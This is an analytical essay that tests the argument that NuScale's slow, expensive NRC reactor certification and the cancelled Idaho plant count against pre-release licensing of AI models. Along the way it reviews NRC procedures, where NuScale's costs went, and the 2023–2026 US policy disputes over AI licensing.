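# NuScale's reactor certification as an argument against licensing each AI model

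## What is the argument from NuScale, and who makes it?

NuScale Power is an American company that designs small nuclear reactors. In 2016 it asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that must approve civilian reactors before anyone builds or runs them, to certify its design. NRC staff completed the safety review in 2020 and the commission issued the certification in 2023, by which time NuScale had reported costs of more than $500 million. Later that year NuScale and its customers cancelled the first planned plant. Some politicians and AI executives have proposed that governments license AI models as well, and the reactor's history can serve as a warning against doing so. The argument has four steps:

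1. Approval cost NuScale more than $500 million and took about six years.
2. Nobody ever built the reactor that the NRC approved.
3. Licensing each AI model would impose similar burdens on AI developers.
4. Governments should therefore not require a licence before a developer releases an AI model.

The conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that licensing the reactor added too little safety to justify the time and money it took. Without that premise, the figures show only that approval was slow and expensive.

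### What the NRC approves

The NRC regulates a reactor from design to dismantling. The legal standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the applicant has to supply the analyses and test data to meet it. A small modular reactor produces up to about 300 megawatts of electricity, compared with about 1,000 for a conventional large reactor. Its makers intend to build most of it in a factory and hope to sell many identical units, which makes a single approval of the design attractive.

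The National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) describes two main routes for a company that wants to build a plant at a particular site. On the older route, the company first gets a construction permit, for which the NRC examines the site closely but asks for only a general description of the reactor. During construction, the company applies for a separate operating licence, which it needs before it can load fuel. This lets it start building early, but the NRC may demand expensive changes when the plant is nearly finished. On the newer route, which dates from the late 1980s, the company gets a combined licence to build and operate. The licence lists inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass before fuel is loaded, so the company knows the terms in advance.

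A reactor designer can also seek approval of the design itself, before any customer has decided to build. Design certification is an NRC rule covering the nuclear part of the plant, and anyone who later applies for a combined licence can cite it instead of arguing the same safety questions again. A standard design approval is weaker because it binds the NRC's staff but not the commissioners or the agency's licensing judges. Neither permits construction. The National Academies point out that both tend to fix a design early, so changes found necessary during construction may need new approval.

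The argument from NuScale is about the NRC as it worked between 2016 and 2023, when NuScale was seeking certification. The agency has since changed a good deal. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that by February 2026 President Trump had fired a Democratic commissioner, replaced the chair and required White House review of all the agency's draft rules, with an overhaul of existing rules to follow.

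### How the NRC entered the AI debate

Pre-market licensing of AI would bar developers from releasing a model until a government body had approved it. Requiring developers to publish test results, or holding them liable for harm, would leave the decision to release with them.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes one such system in detail. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model whose training would use more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold no model had reached when the paper appeared. Development would pass through five phases: ideation, preparation before training, training, a demonstration of compliance, and monitoring after deployment. The developer would need the agency's consent to move from each phase to the next, so the agency could stop a model before training began as well as before release.

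The NRC became a reference point for AI regulation on 16 May 2023, when a senator suggested it as a model at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Three witnesses testified. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the NRC was "a great analogy". The AI researcher Gary Marcus preferred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM was more reserved, and reminded the senators that existing law already holds companies responsible for much of what they do with AI.

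Ronald Bailey objected the same day in the libertarian magazine Reason, in an article titled *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the NRC had "regulated the nuclear power industry to near death", which led to more deaths from pollution and more greenhouse gas than if the industry had been larger. He argued that a similar agency for AI would withhold the technology's benefits and add little safety. This is already most of the argument from NuScale, but applied to a whole industry. Bailey did not explain how NRC review had caused the decline or give the costs of any single application.

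Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, went ahead and released a framework that called for a new AI agency, licensing requirements and greater liability for developers. Congress did not enact it. In *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, Mangu-Ward (2024) criticized the framework and other federal proposals, arguing that politicians were unlikely to see the way forward when the experts could not.

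### The proposal returns in 2026

The next push came from an administration that had taken office opposed to AI regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) with a striking ability to find and exploit flaws in software. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order to release such models to the public after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported.

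The White House soon backed away. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, said that Trump would empower innovators, not bureaucracy, but stopped short of contradicting Hassett. Trump then called off a signing planned for 21 May, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). Phone calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives had reportedly helped change his mind (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

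The order Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. A commentary in Just Security argued that, in any case, Trump could not lawfully have imposed a licence without a statute to base it on.

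On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, a related model that was publicly available. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a federal ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice the public lost access to the model altogether. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE (2026) reported that the company did so under protest, saying it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". News came on 8 July that officials had cleared the models for general release. Days earlier, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, had repeated that there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

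Critics with quite different politics concluded that licensing had arrived anyway. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, called the programme voluntary "in name only" and asked Congress to write proper rules, with disclosure and a right to go to court. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. The government finished its framework for voluntary testing in August and was still keeping it secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders could not tell about it, beginning with which models it covers.

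On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary accord, covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Formal licensing had therefore lost by the autumn, although the government had shown that it could hold back a model when it wished. That gives opponents of licensing an example from AI itself, though with a different fault. NuScale went through a review that lasted years under published rules, whereas OpenAI waited about twelve days under rules that nobody outside the process could read.

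### The case against approval before release

The two fullest statements of the critics' case both come from the technology-policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson. In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, published by the R Street Institute in 2023, their objections were mainly institutional. They argued that the United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software or computers. They also wrote that an AI agency would have no speciality of its own, because judging AI in transport takes different knowledge from judging AI in music, and existing agencies already have much of that knowledge. Finally, they expected regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Leading developers would help to write the first rules and would benefit from any costs that fell harder on their rivals.

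Thierer and Chilson also objected that a mandatory audit may be out of date before the auditors finish it, because companies update AI systems every week or even every day. The objection is stronger against licensing, where a company has to wait for approval before releasing its product. Its strength depends on what triggers a new review, and most of it would not apply if the regulator reviewed only major new models.

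Thierer and Chilson's reply to Hassett, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), argues that slow approval harms people. Its main example is the beta blocker propranolol. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after European patients could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Thierer and Chilson cite estimates that these and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. They attribute the caution to the public, which blames an agency when an approved drug does harm but hardly notices the patients who die waiting for a useful one. They argue that an AI regulator would face the same incentive, and that a late model could delay progress across the whole economy, while a late drug harms only the people who needed it.

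They add that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be released and replaced in 10 to 15 months. The comparison is weaker than it looks because their figure for drugs runs from discovery to registration. It includes years of laboratory work and clinical trials, so it is a poor guide to how long the regulator itself takes to decide. The point about blame still holds, since it does not depend on how long a review takes. The essay does not estimate the harm that review before release might prevent, so a reader cannot tell whether the delay would be worth it.

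Thierer and Chilson also raise two objections that have no counterpart in the NuScale story. They think compulsory approval may amount to prior restraint, because AI models produce text and images. Prior restraint is the censorship of speech before publication, which the US Constitution almost always forbids. They also argue that start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers could not survive a long wait for approval, though a large company could. Instead, they favour voluntary testing, shared standards and early access for people who defend computer networks, which is close to what the text of the June order sets out.

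### Where NuScale comes in

Neither of these essays mentions NuScale or the NRC. The reactor's costs come up in a separate dispute about nuclear power. In January 2025 the economist Alex Tabarrok cited them in *Nuclear Deregulation*, a Marginal Revolution blog post supporting a lawsuit by Texas and others against the NRC's practice of requiring licences for even the smallest reactors. Tabarrok drew on a *Wall Street Journal* article by Koopman and Dourado, who read the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as requiring a federal licence only where a reactor matters for national defence or affects public health and safety. They said that some new designs of about 20 megawatts or less would release almost no radiation even in a meltdown. Tabarrok concluded that the NRC should leave such reactors alone and that the law should treat them like X-ray machines or gas turbines, so that engineers could improve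 them by building them.

The post uses NuScale to illustrate the burden of the present system. Certification took more than $500 million, two million hours of labour and millions of pages of information, and a licence is still required. The example fits only loosely, because NuScale's certified reactor produces 50 megawatts, well above the size at issue in the lawsuit. The post also predicts that the licence will "multiply these costs", although certification is meant to spare later applicants a second review of the design.

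Opponents of AI regulation appeal to the history of the nuclear industry as a whole, rather than to NuScale. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok observed that governments had regulated nuclear technology strictly, built enough weapons to endanger everyone, and cracked down on civilian nuclear power. He expected the same pattern with AI. A commenter, tlevin, replied that a few bad precedents prove little unless regulatory failures can be shown to be more relevant to AI, or more common, than successes such as the Clean Air Act and the ban on leaded petrol. The same reply applies to an argument based on one reactor. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), a paper about AI, mentions NuScale's $500 million, but it proposes using AI to speed up reactor licensing and takes no position on licensing AI.

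The four-step argument combines two arguments made by different people, none of whom should be held responsible for the whole. Bailey and Mangu-Ward reject the NRC as a template for AI without mentioning NuScale, and Alex Tabarrok uses NuScale against the NRC without mentioning AI. Combining the arguments adds a cost and a timetable to Bailey's complaint, which had neither. It also creates a difficulty, because Alex Tabarrok objects to an agency that treats small, safe reactors as if they were large and dangerous. Applied to AI, that reasoning would exempt models that can do little harm but would not by itself exempt a model with the hacking ability of Mythos.

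## What did NuScale's certification take, and what did the money buy?

The argument from NuScale begins with two accurate figures, a cost of more than $500 million and a duration of about six years. But NuScale had apparently spent the $500 million before the NRC's review began, much of it on ordinary engineering, and the review of the reactor's safety took less than three and a half of the six years.

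### From the first talks to the final rule

McGough (2014), testifying to Congress for NuScale, named the uncertain length of licensing as one of the project's biggest remaining risks. The company had begun discussing its design with the NRC in April 2008. Such early talks are voluntary and let NRC staff learn about an unfamiliar reactor before any deadline applies. In 2012, for example, NuScale sent the agency a list of where its design departed from the usual ways of meeting the rules. Staff praised the practice in the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), a study of how the agency had handled the case.

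NuScale dated its application 31 December 2016. The NRC accepted it for review in March 2017, according to the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*, and allowed 42 months for the technical work. It published the final safety evaluation on 28 August 2020, about 41 months after acceptance. In September, NRC staff issued a standard design approval.

Certification took almost 30 months more because the NRC had to complete the full federal rulemaking process. The agency published a draft rule in July 2021 and gave the public 105 days to comment, including an extension. Meanwhile, it was handling a formal internal dissent over how NuScale calculated the effect of an earthquake on the reactor building. Managers resolved the dissent in May 2022 without changing the staff's conclusion, and the commissioners voted for certification that July. The NRC published the final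 rule, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), on 19 January 2023, and it took effect on 21 February.

The rulemaking is a more likely source of waste in the six years than the safety review. The staff had finished its safety analysis by August 2020, except for the earthquake question, and NuScale was telling customers they could go ahead with their plans.

The NRC kept to its schedule, but the schedule covered only part of the process. In *Recommendations to Improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Licensing and Approval Process*, Burdick, Wagner and Gehin (2023) point out that the agency's targets run from acceptance of an application to the final safety evaluation, which leaves out the check before acceptance and any legal steps after the evaluation. The three work at Idaho National Laboratory, the government's nuclear research centre, and think the NRC could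 halve some of its targets.

### A small reactor under rules for large ones

The certified module produces 50 megawatts of electricity, and one building holds up to 12 modules in a shared pool of water below ground level. Water circulates through the core without pumps because it rises when hot and sinks as it cools. After an accident, the reactor needs no pumps to inject water and no emergency diesel generators, since the pool absorbs the heat.

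Many NRC rules are written for plants that need things NuScale's design does not. One rule requires reliable on-site and off-site power to keep the core cool in an accident. Another requires a licensed operator at the controls of every fuelled reactor, and its staffing table covers at most two reactors per control room. NuScale wanted six operators to run twelve reactors from one room. It asked for 17 exemptions in total, and the NRC granted them all.

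Gilbert, Greenwald and Ibarra (2021), in *Unlocking Advanced Nuclear Innovation*, argue that this kind of mismatch makes the first reviews of new designs slower and more expensive than reviews of conventional ones, even when the new reactor is safer. They wrote for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors. Both the company and the staff have to work out which rules do not fit and justify each exception. But some of this is real safety work. Before the NRC could waive the rule on electricity, it had to be satisfied that the reactor would stay cool without power.

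One such question concerned the emergency cooling valves. If the reactor loses its normal cooling, three valves open and let steam out of the reactor vessel into the steel containment around it. The steam condenses there, and two more valves let the water flow back to the core. All five must stay shut while the reactor is at high pressure, because opening them too early could damage the fuel. NuScale therefore fitted each with a smaller valve, called an inadvertent actuation block valve, which holds the main valve closed until the pressure has dropped.

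Nuclear regulators usually require designers to show that a plant would remain safe if any one active component failed. NuScale had not done this for a block valve failing to close. The disagreement went to the commissioners, who in July 2019 told the staff to carry on without assuming that failure. They considered this consistent with the agency's limits on the overall risk of core damage and with its policy of taking the likelihood of a failure into account.

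NuScale also had to show that the valve worked. The valve was not in the design NuScale described at its first meetings with the staff, and the company had not finished testing it when it filed. Tests during the review led NuScale to modify both the main valve and the block valve and to redo part of its safety analysis, which took both sides a lot of unplanned time. The commissioners' ruling supports NuScale's complaint that staff applied old rules too rigidly, but the testing is much harder to call red tape, since a builder who skipped it would have installed valves that needed changing.

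NRC staff counted 29 "highly challenging issues" in the review. One was that boron, which is dissolved in the cooling water to damp the nuclear reaction, could become unevenly spread after an accident and let the reaction restart. Another concerned the pressure inside the containment, where test results led NuScale to raise the design pressure and the starting level of the pool. The review therefore coincided with real changes to the safety of the design, but the NRC did not necessarily cause them all, because NuScale made some on its own initiative while completing the design.

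### Where the $500 million went

On the day the safety review ended, NuScale Power announced that it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour "to develop the information needed to prepare" its application. Two million hours is roughly a year's work for a thousand people. The application ran to 12,000 pages. NuScale also provided 14 topical reports, each covering one technical subject and reusable in later applications, and two million pages of supporting material for NRC auditors.

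The same figures were already circulating when NuScale applied. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *It Cost $500 Million To Get The Gov’t To CONSIDER New Nuclear* says the application alone took $500 million and two million hours. The article must date from about January 2017, because it says NuScale applied that Thursday and that 40 months of review were still to come. The $500 million cannot have been the price of the review, because the review had not started.

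NuScale itself later blurred the distinction when it wrote to the NRC in February 2021 that "application development and review costs exceeded half a billion dollars". The two statements are compatible, because a company that had spent $500 million by the time it filed had certainly spent more by the end. But it is easy to read the letter, and Alex Tabarrok's blog post, as saying that the whole sum was the cost of regulation.

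The NRC's fees were much smaller. The agency has to recover most of its budget from the industry, so it charges applicants by the hour. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) put NuScale's fees at $12 million for the early talks and about $29 million for the first 14 months of review. The institute, the industry's trade association, reported that NuScale expected to pay $55 million to $65 million for the review and rulemaking together. Gilbert and colleagues later estimated the total at $70 million.

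A rough calculation gives a similar answer. NuScale counted more than 250,000 hours of NRC review. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2023) lists an hourly rate of $258 around the time of filing and $290 in 2022. At those rates, the review would have cost between $65 million and $73 million, not counting the early talks. Of the $500 million NuScale had spent when it filed, only the $12 million for those talks, a little over 2 per cent, had gone to the regulator.

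These fees are still a serious burden for a company with nothing to sell. Gilbert and colleagues add that an applicant cannot know the final bill in advance, and that the first company with a new kind of reactor pays to train NRC staff who then review its competitors' designs more quickly. Some applicants still see a use for fees. Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts* (2021) reported that Caroline Cochran, a co-founder of the reactor company Oklo, said companies might file frivolous applications for publicity if there were no fees.

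Taxpayers also paid part of the cost. NuScale Power told a Senate committee that the Department of Energy had selected it in December 2013 for up to $217 million over five years, which the company had to match. The money was for engineering, analysis and testing as well as licensing. If NuScale drew the full amount and spent it all on the application, the award would have covered about 43 per cent of the $500 million. The U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Approves NuScale Power’s Uprated Small Modular Reactor Design* gives a total of more than $575 million, but that includes support for a later version of the reactor.

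NuScale would probably have spent a large part of the $500 million even if no regulator had existed. *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (Bradford, 2015), an article on the NRC's blog, described a small-reactor company that had invested about $300 million in its design, of which only $4 million had gone on NRC fees. Bradford did not name the company, but a reader's comment took it to be NuScale. Bradford ran the NRC branch responsible for such reactors and had an interest in making the fees look small. Still, any builder would need to know that water circulates fast enough to cool the core and that the valves open at the right pressure, because a utility would be unlikely to buy the reactor otherwise.

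NuScale did other work to satisfy the NRC. Without a regulator, it would not have had to justify 17 exemptions or keep two million pages ready for auditors. In the same 2021 letter, NuScale also argued that the NRC demanded design details and test data before certification that later inspections and quality checks would have covered. It said this raised costs "without improving the safety of the constructed facility". The NRC's staff replied that they had to reach a safety finding at the certification stage, but conceded that the suggestion had merit and that they could rely more on later checks.

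NuScale gave one total for both kinds of work, so the cost of regulation lies somewhere between the NRC's fees and that total. If Bradford's company was NuScale, its spending rose from about $300 million to $500 million in the fifteen months or so before it filed, when the application would have taken the most work. This suggests that regulation cost much more than the fees, but the evidence is weak because the company was also designing and testing the reactor in those months.

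### What the certificate settled and what it left open

NuScale got a regulation that certifies its reactor by name. Fortune (2023) reported that the reactor was the seventh design cleared for use in the United States, and the first that was not a large conventional reactor. The regulation includes the special staffing rule, so a company that builds the certified plant does not have to argue again for six operators.

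The 2020 standard design approval had already given customers most of the technical content, though Power Magazine notes that such approvals lack the legal finality of a certification. The certification, which took another 30 months, therefore added protection against settled questions being reopened, and only for buyers of that exact design. NuScale was already advertising a 60-megawatt module in August 2020, and its later 77-megawatt version needed its own approval.

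The rule also left three safety issues for whoever applied to build a plant:

- Pipes and ducts pass through a radiation shield near the reactors, and NuScale had not supplied enough detail for the NRC to confirm that workers' doses would stay within limits.
- A system for monitoring combustible gas after an accident might leak radioactive material outside the containment, and workers might be unable to close it off safely.
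- The flow of water through the steam generator tubes might surge back and forth and damage them.

The surging is the most serious of these. NuScale first stated in its application that devices at the mouth of each tube would prevent it. In later revisions, it claimed only that they would reduce the surging to acceptable limits, and then that they would make it less likely. NuScale had tested the devices with water flowing steadily forwards, never in reverse. If a device broke, it could damage several tubes at once and interfere with the systems that cool the core. The NRC noticed the gaps only after preparing an advanced version of its safety evaluation, and concluded that NuScale had not shown that this part of the design met the rules.

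The NRC certified the reactor with issues still open because it judged each one narrow enough for a later applicant to resolve without affecting the rest of the design. The decision is evidence against the view that the NRC won't act until every doubt is removed. It also means that a customer in 2023 would have had a certified reactor whose steam generator still needed analysis.

### The NRC and the industry on what went wrong

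In its lessons-learned study, the NRC credited itself with meeting the schedule and explained why the work had been harder than necessary. It put some of the blame on NuScale. The company had applied before it finished designing its piping, and did the calculations during the staff's review. It had also asked for 60 days to answer each of the staff's questions, twice what the staff had proposed, and met that limit only about 70 per cent of the time.

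The staff also criticized the NRC's own handling of the review. The NRC had divided the work among specialist branches, and reviewers did not always know how much their topic mattered to the reactor's overall risk, so some worked hard on minor points. Early in the review, they often sent formal written questions when an audit of NuScale's files might have been quicker. The agency never gave NuScale an estimate of the hours the review would take, and it did not notice in time that it was exceeding its internal estimates.

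In 2018, the Nuclear Energy Institute calculated that the NRC's fees for reviewing a design, adjusted for inflation, had more than quadrupled since the late 1990s. It thought NuScale should have paid much less than earlier applicants, because NuScale's reactor has a third as many safety systems as a large one. NRC records give this some support. The agency spent between 108,000 and 257,104 staff hours on each of six certifications, so NuScale's quarter of a million hours put one of the simplest reactors at or near the top of the range.

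The institute attributed the trend to the regulator, reasoning that applicants copy successful applications, so the quality of their submissions stays much the same. NuScale's unfinished piping and untested valves cast doubt on that assumption. The 2018 report also credits a NuScale vice-president as a significant contributor, and in the NRC's study staff assessed their own performance, so the points on which the two agree deserve the most weight. Both recommend that reviewers concentrate on what matters most to safety and tell applicants at the outset how long a review will take and what it will cost.

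NuScale and the institute disagreed with the staff about remedies. In 2021 the institute asked for reviews that would take less than two years and cost less than $10 million. The staff set no such target, answering that costs depend on the complexity of the design and the quality of the application. NuScale wanted a formal process for appealing the staff's interpretation of a rule. The staff turned this down too, because applicants could already take a dispute to senior managers or the commissioners, as NuScale had done over the block valve.

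The NRC has since become faster in at least some cases. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) reports that TerraPower, a developer of a different kind of reactor, got a construction permit in March 2026 after 18 months, when the NRC had planned on 27. A construction permit requires less design detail than a certification, so that review is not directly comparable to NuScale's. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*, the NRC also put fixed caps on its fees in June 2026, so applicants now know in advance the most they can be charged for a review.

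## Why was the first NuScale plant cancelled, and was licensing to blame?

Nobody has built the reactor that the NRC certified, but this counts against licensing only if licensing was the reason. The developers of the first planned plant, the Carbon Free Power Project in Idaho, cancelled it because they could not sell enough of its electricity in advance. Its estimated cost had risen by three-quarters in little more than a year. Licensing may have contributed, though less directly than the argument from NuScale implies.

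### The towns, the site and the price

The customer was Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems (UAMPS), a public body that arranges power supplies for 50 local utilities in seven western states. In 2016 it chose a site at Idaho National Laboratory, near Idaho Falls. The Department of Energy agreed in 2020 to pay up to $1.4 billion towards the plant, and work on a combined licence application began the next year, according to World Nuclear News' *Idaho SMR project terminated*. At the end of 2022 NuScale ordered the first of the materials that take a long time to make from Doosan, a Korean manufacturer.

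Each UAMPS member chose whether to sign up to buy power from the plant, and the schedule included "off-ramps" at which those who had signed could leave. Eight municipalities left in October 2020, when the plan was for twelve modules producing 720 megawatts at a cost of $6.1 billion. Makhijani and Ramana (2023), in *Questions for NuScale VOYGR Reactor Certification*, attribute the departures partly to repeated increases in the cost estimate. UAMPS then changed the plan to six larger modules of 77 megawatts each, for a total of 462 megawatts. The first was due to start in 2029.

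In November 2021 the head of UAMPS put the smaller plan's full cost, including financing and inflation, at $5.32 billion, but in January 2023 UAMPS raised the figure to $9.3 billion, more than the estimate for the larger plan. Per kilowatt of capacity, the three estimates come to roughly $8,500 for the larger plan, then $11,500 and $20,000 for the smaller one, although they may not all have covered the same items.

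The target price of the electricity rose from $58 to $89 a megawatt-hour in January 2023. NuScale attributed the increase to a "changing financial landscape" for energy projects across the country, Utility Dive reported. Wesoff's *Future of small reactors at stake as NuScale deal flops* lists more expensive materials, high interest rates and inflation.

That March NuScale said the project needed buyers for 80 per cent of its output, or about 370 megawatts, by February 2024. On 8 November 2023 NuScale and UAMPS ended the project, saying it was "unlikely that the project will have enough subscription to continue toward deployment". NuScale's chief executive, John Hopkins, told investors that 80 per cent "was just not achievable". According to Bloomberg's *First US Small Nuke Project Canceled After Costs Climb 53%*, NuScale agreed to pay UAMPS a $49.8 million termination fee, and the government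 had by then paid out $232 million of its award.

### A larger reactor and a second review

The Idaho plant would not have used the 50-megawatt reactor that the NRC certified in 2023. By February 2023, when the certification took effect, Makhijani and Ramana could no longer find that reactor on NuScale's website. So one reason nobody built it is that NuScale had stopped selling it.

The larger module was economically attractive because each unit would produce over 50 per cent more electricity. But its heat output would also rise from 160 to 250 megawatts, so the NRC had to review the safety analysis again. This time NuScale asked only for a standard design approval, which requires no rulemaking.

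NuScale first showed the staff a draft of its application, and in November 2022 they replied with 99 significant observations. One was that NuScale's analysis of how a severe accident would develop appeared unchanged, although the reactor was now more powerful. NuScale still filed on schedule, at the turn of the year. In March 2023 the staff told the company that the application lacked information on water surging in the steam generator tubes, the most serious issue the certification had left open. They gave NuScale until September to supply test data and comparisons with its computer models. Meanwhile, they began reading parts of the application but would not yet promise to accept it.

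Makhijani and Ramana are critics of the project and wrote for an environmental group, but these details come from the NRC's own letters. Some of the second review was about safety, since more heat in the core changes what happens in an accident.

The NRC approved the 77-megawatt design in May 2025, about 29 months after NuScale applied. The 50-megawatt design had taken about 44 months to reach the same kind of approval, so the second review was a third shorter, even including the time NuScale spent filling gaps. This was to be expected, because much of the design had already been reviewed. The U.S. Department of Energy noted that companies can now cite the design when applying for combined licences or construction permits. The approval came a year and a half after the Idaho project was cancelled, but it was not late by the project's own timetable, which had early construction work starting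 in mid-2025.

### Did licensing kill the plant?

The main argument for blaming licensing is that it delayed the project. If the NRC had approved a NuScale reactor several years sooner, UAMPS might have borrowed the money and bought the materials before interest rates and prices rose. A slow project also gives its customers more chances to leave. And NuScale wanted firm commitments by February 2024, before the NRC had approved either the 77-megawatt module or the plant, so small towns would have had to bear some of the risk that approval would come late or on expensive terms.

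Licensing also made it costly for NuScale to improve its product. A company that finds a cheaper design while the regulator is reviewing its old one must either build the old one or go through review again, as NuScale chose to do.

However, the timing fits this account poorly. The eight municipalities left in October 2020, a month after NRC staff had approved the 50-megawatt design and before the price rises that NuScale later blamed. A year later, the target price was still $58, and buyers had signed contracts for 101 megawatts, about 22 per cent of the six-module plant's capacity. More might have signed as the plant came closer to being built, but the project was short of buyers even at $58.

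Some of the delay also came before the NRC had anything to review. In 2010 NuScale still expected to apply for certification in 2012, but it did not apply until the end of 2016. The rulemaking after 2020 probably did not delay the plant, because it concerned a module the project no longer planned to use.

Licensing was not blocking the project when it ended. UAMPS's *Carbon Free Power Project*, an archived page about the plant, says the combined licence application was on track for filing in January 2024 and was complete enough to serve as a model for later projects. In July 2023 the project asked the NRC for permission to start limited work on the site before receiving the full licence. NuScale still had an application before the NRC and may not have wanted to criticize the agency in public, so its silence about licensing is weak evidence that licensing wasn't a problem. But the two parties'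 explanation about the buyers agrees with the contract figures.

Other observers gave reasons that had nothing to do with the NRC. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which had complained for years about the cost of NRC reviews, said the issue was how comfortable customers felt going first. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a long-standing critic of the industry, said small reactors would always produce more expensive electricity than large ones because they lose economies of scale. Buyers also had recent reasons to be cautious. The cost of the two large reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had risen from $14 billion to more than $30 billion, and in one survey of 180 nuclear construction projects, 175 had cost increases and delays.

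It is harder to say how much regulation added to the $9.3 billion, because the published totals for Idaho do not separate regulatory costs from the rest. A nuclear plant has to meet NRC requirements in its materials, security and construction as well as in its application. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) says that security upgrades and regulatory practices added substantial costs to the large American reactors begun in the early 2010s. The estimate for Idaho rose by almost $4 billion between 2021 and 2023. That is about eight times the $500 million NuScale had spent on its first application by the time it filed, and the NRC may not have been responsible for all of that spending.

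No one can know whether a plant licensed in, say, 2018 would have found enough buyers. Interest rates were lower then, but cheap gas and wind power had already made nuclear plants hard to sell. Licensing may have further weakened an already weak project. Showing that it caused the cancellation would require evidence that enough towns would have signed up if approval had come sooner, and their behaviour in 2020 and 2021 suggests they would not have.

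### Two permits in 2026

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, got the first US construction permit for a small modular reactor on 29 September 2026. It wants to build a 300-megawatt reactor designed by GE Vernova Hitachi at Clinch River in Tennessee. TVA applied in May 2025. The NRC started its review that July and finished in 14 months instead of the planned 18, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026).

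The NRC then permitted construction of a plant in Texas on 9 November, Patel (2026) reported in *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase*. The chemical company Dow plans to put four 80-megawatt reactors beside its works at Seadrift to supply electricity and steam. X-energy designed the reactors, which use gas instead of water as a coolant. The NRC had not permitted construction of a gas-cooled reactor for almost 60 years. Dow's subsidiary had applied in March 2025. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency had met its 18-month schedule, presumably counting from when it accepted the application.

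Both companies took the older licensing route, so they still need operating licences. Neither needed a certified design. When they applied, NuScale's 50-megawatt reactor was the only small modular design the NRC had approved.

| Applicant and design | NRC decision | Time from application | What the decision allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale, 50 MW | Design approval, September 2020 | About 44 months | Others may cite the design |
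| NuScale, 77 MW | Design approval, May 2025 | About 29 months | Others may cite the design |
| TVA, 300 MW | Construction permit, September 2026 | About 16 months | Building at Clinch River |
| Dow, four units of 80 MW | Construction permit, November 2026 | About 19 months | Building at Seadrift |

The table makes the newer applicants look better than it should, because the NRC has not yet examined their final designs in the detail it required from NuScale. *Small nuclear reactors could soon power the next generation* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes a complaint that the X-energy permit meant "pushing consideration of critical safety questions to a later date", which is a fair description of the older route. TVA had also settled many questions about its site in advance through an early site permit it received in 2019.

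Still, the permits show that a small reactor company could take a different route from NuScale's. Certifying a design is a poor investment if the company changes it before anyone orders a reactor.

No plant has been built under these permits yet, either. TVA has announced no construction date and is still negotiating over who will share the cost, because it does not want its customers to pay the whole cost of being first. Dow's board has not decided to build. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reported that Dow would consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and that the reactors might start early in the next decade. Both companies have permission to build but are hesitating over money, as the towns in Idaho did. GE Vernova Hitachi's first reactor of the type TVA has chosen is already under construction in Canada, under a different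 regulator.

### A faster NRC and its critics

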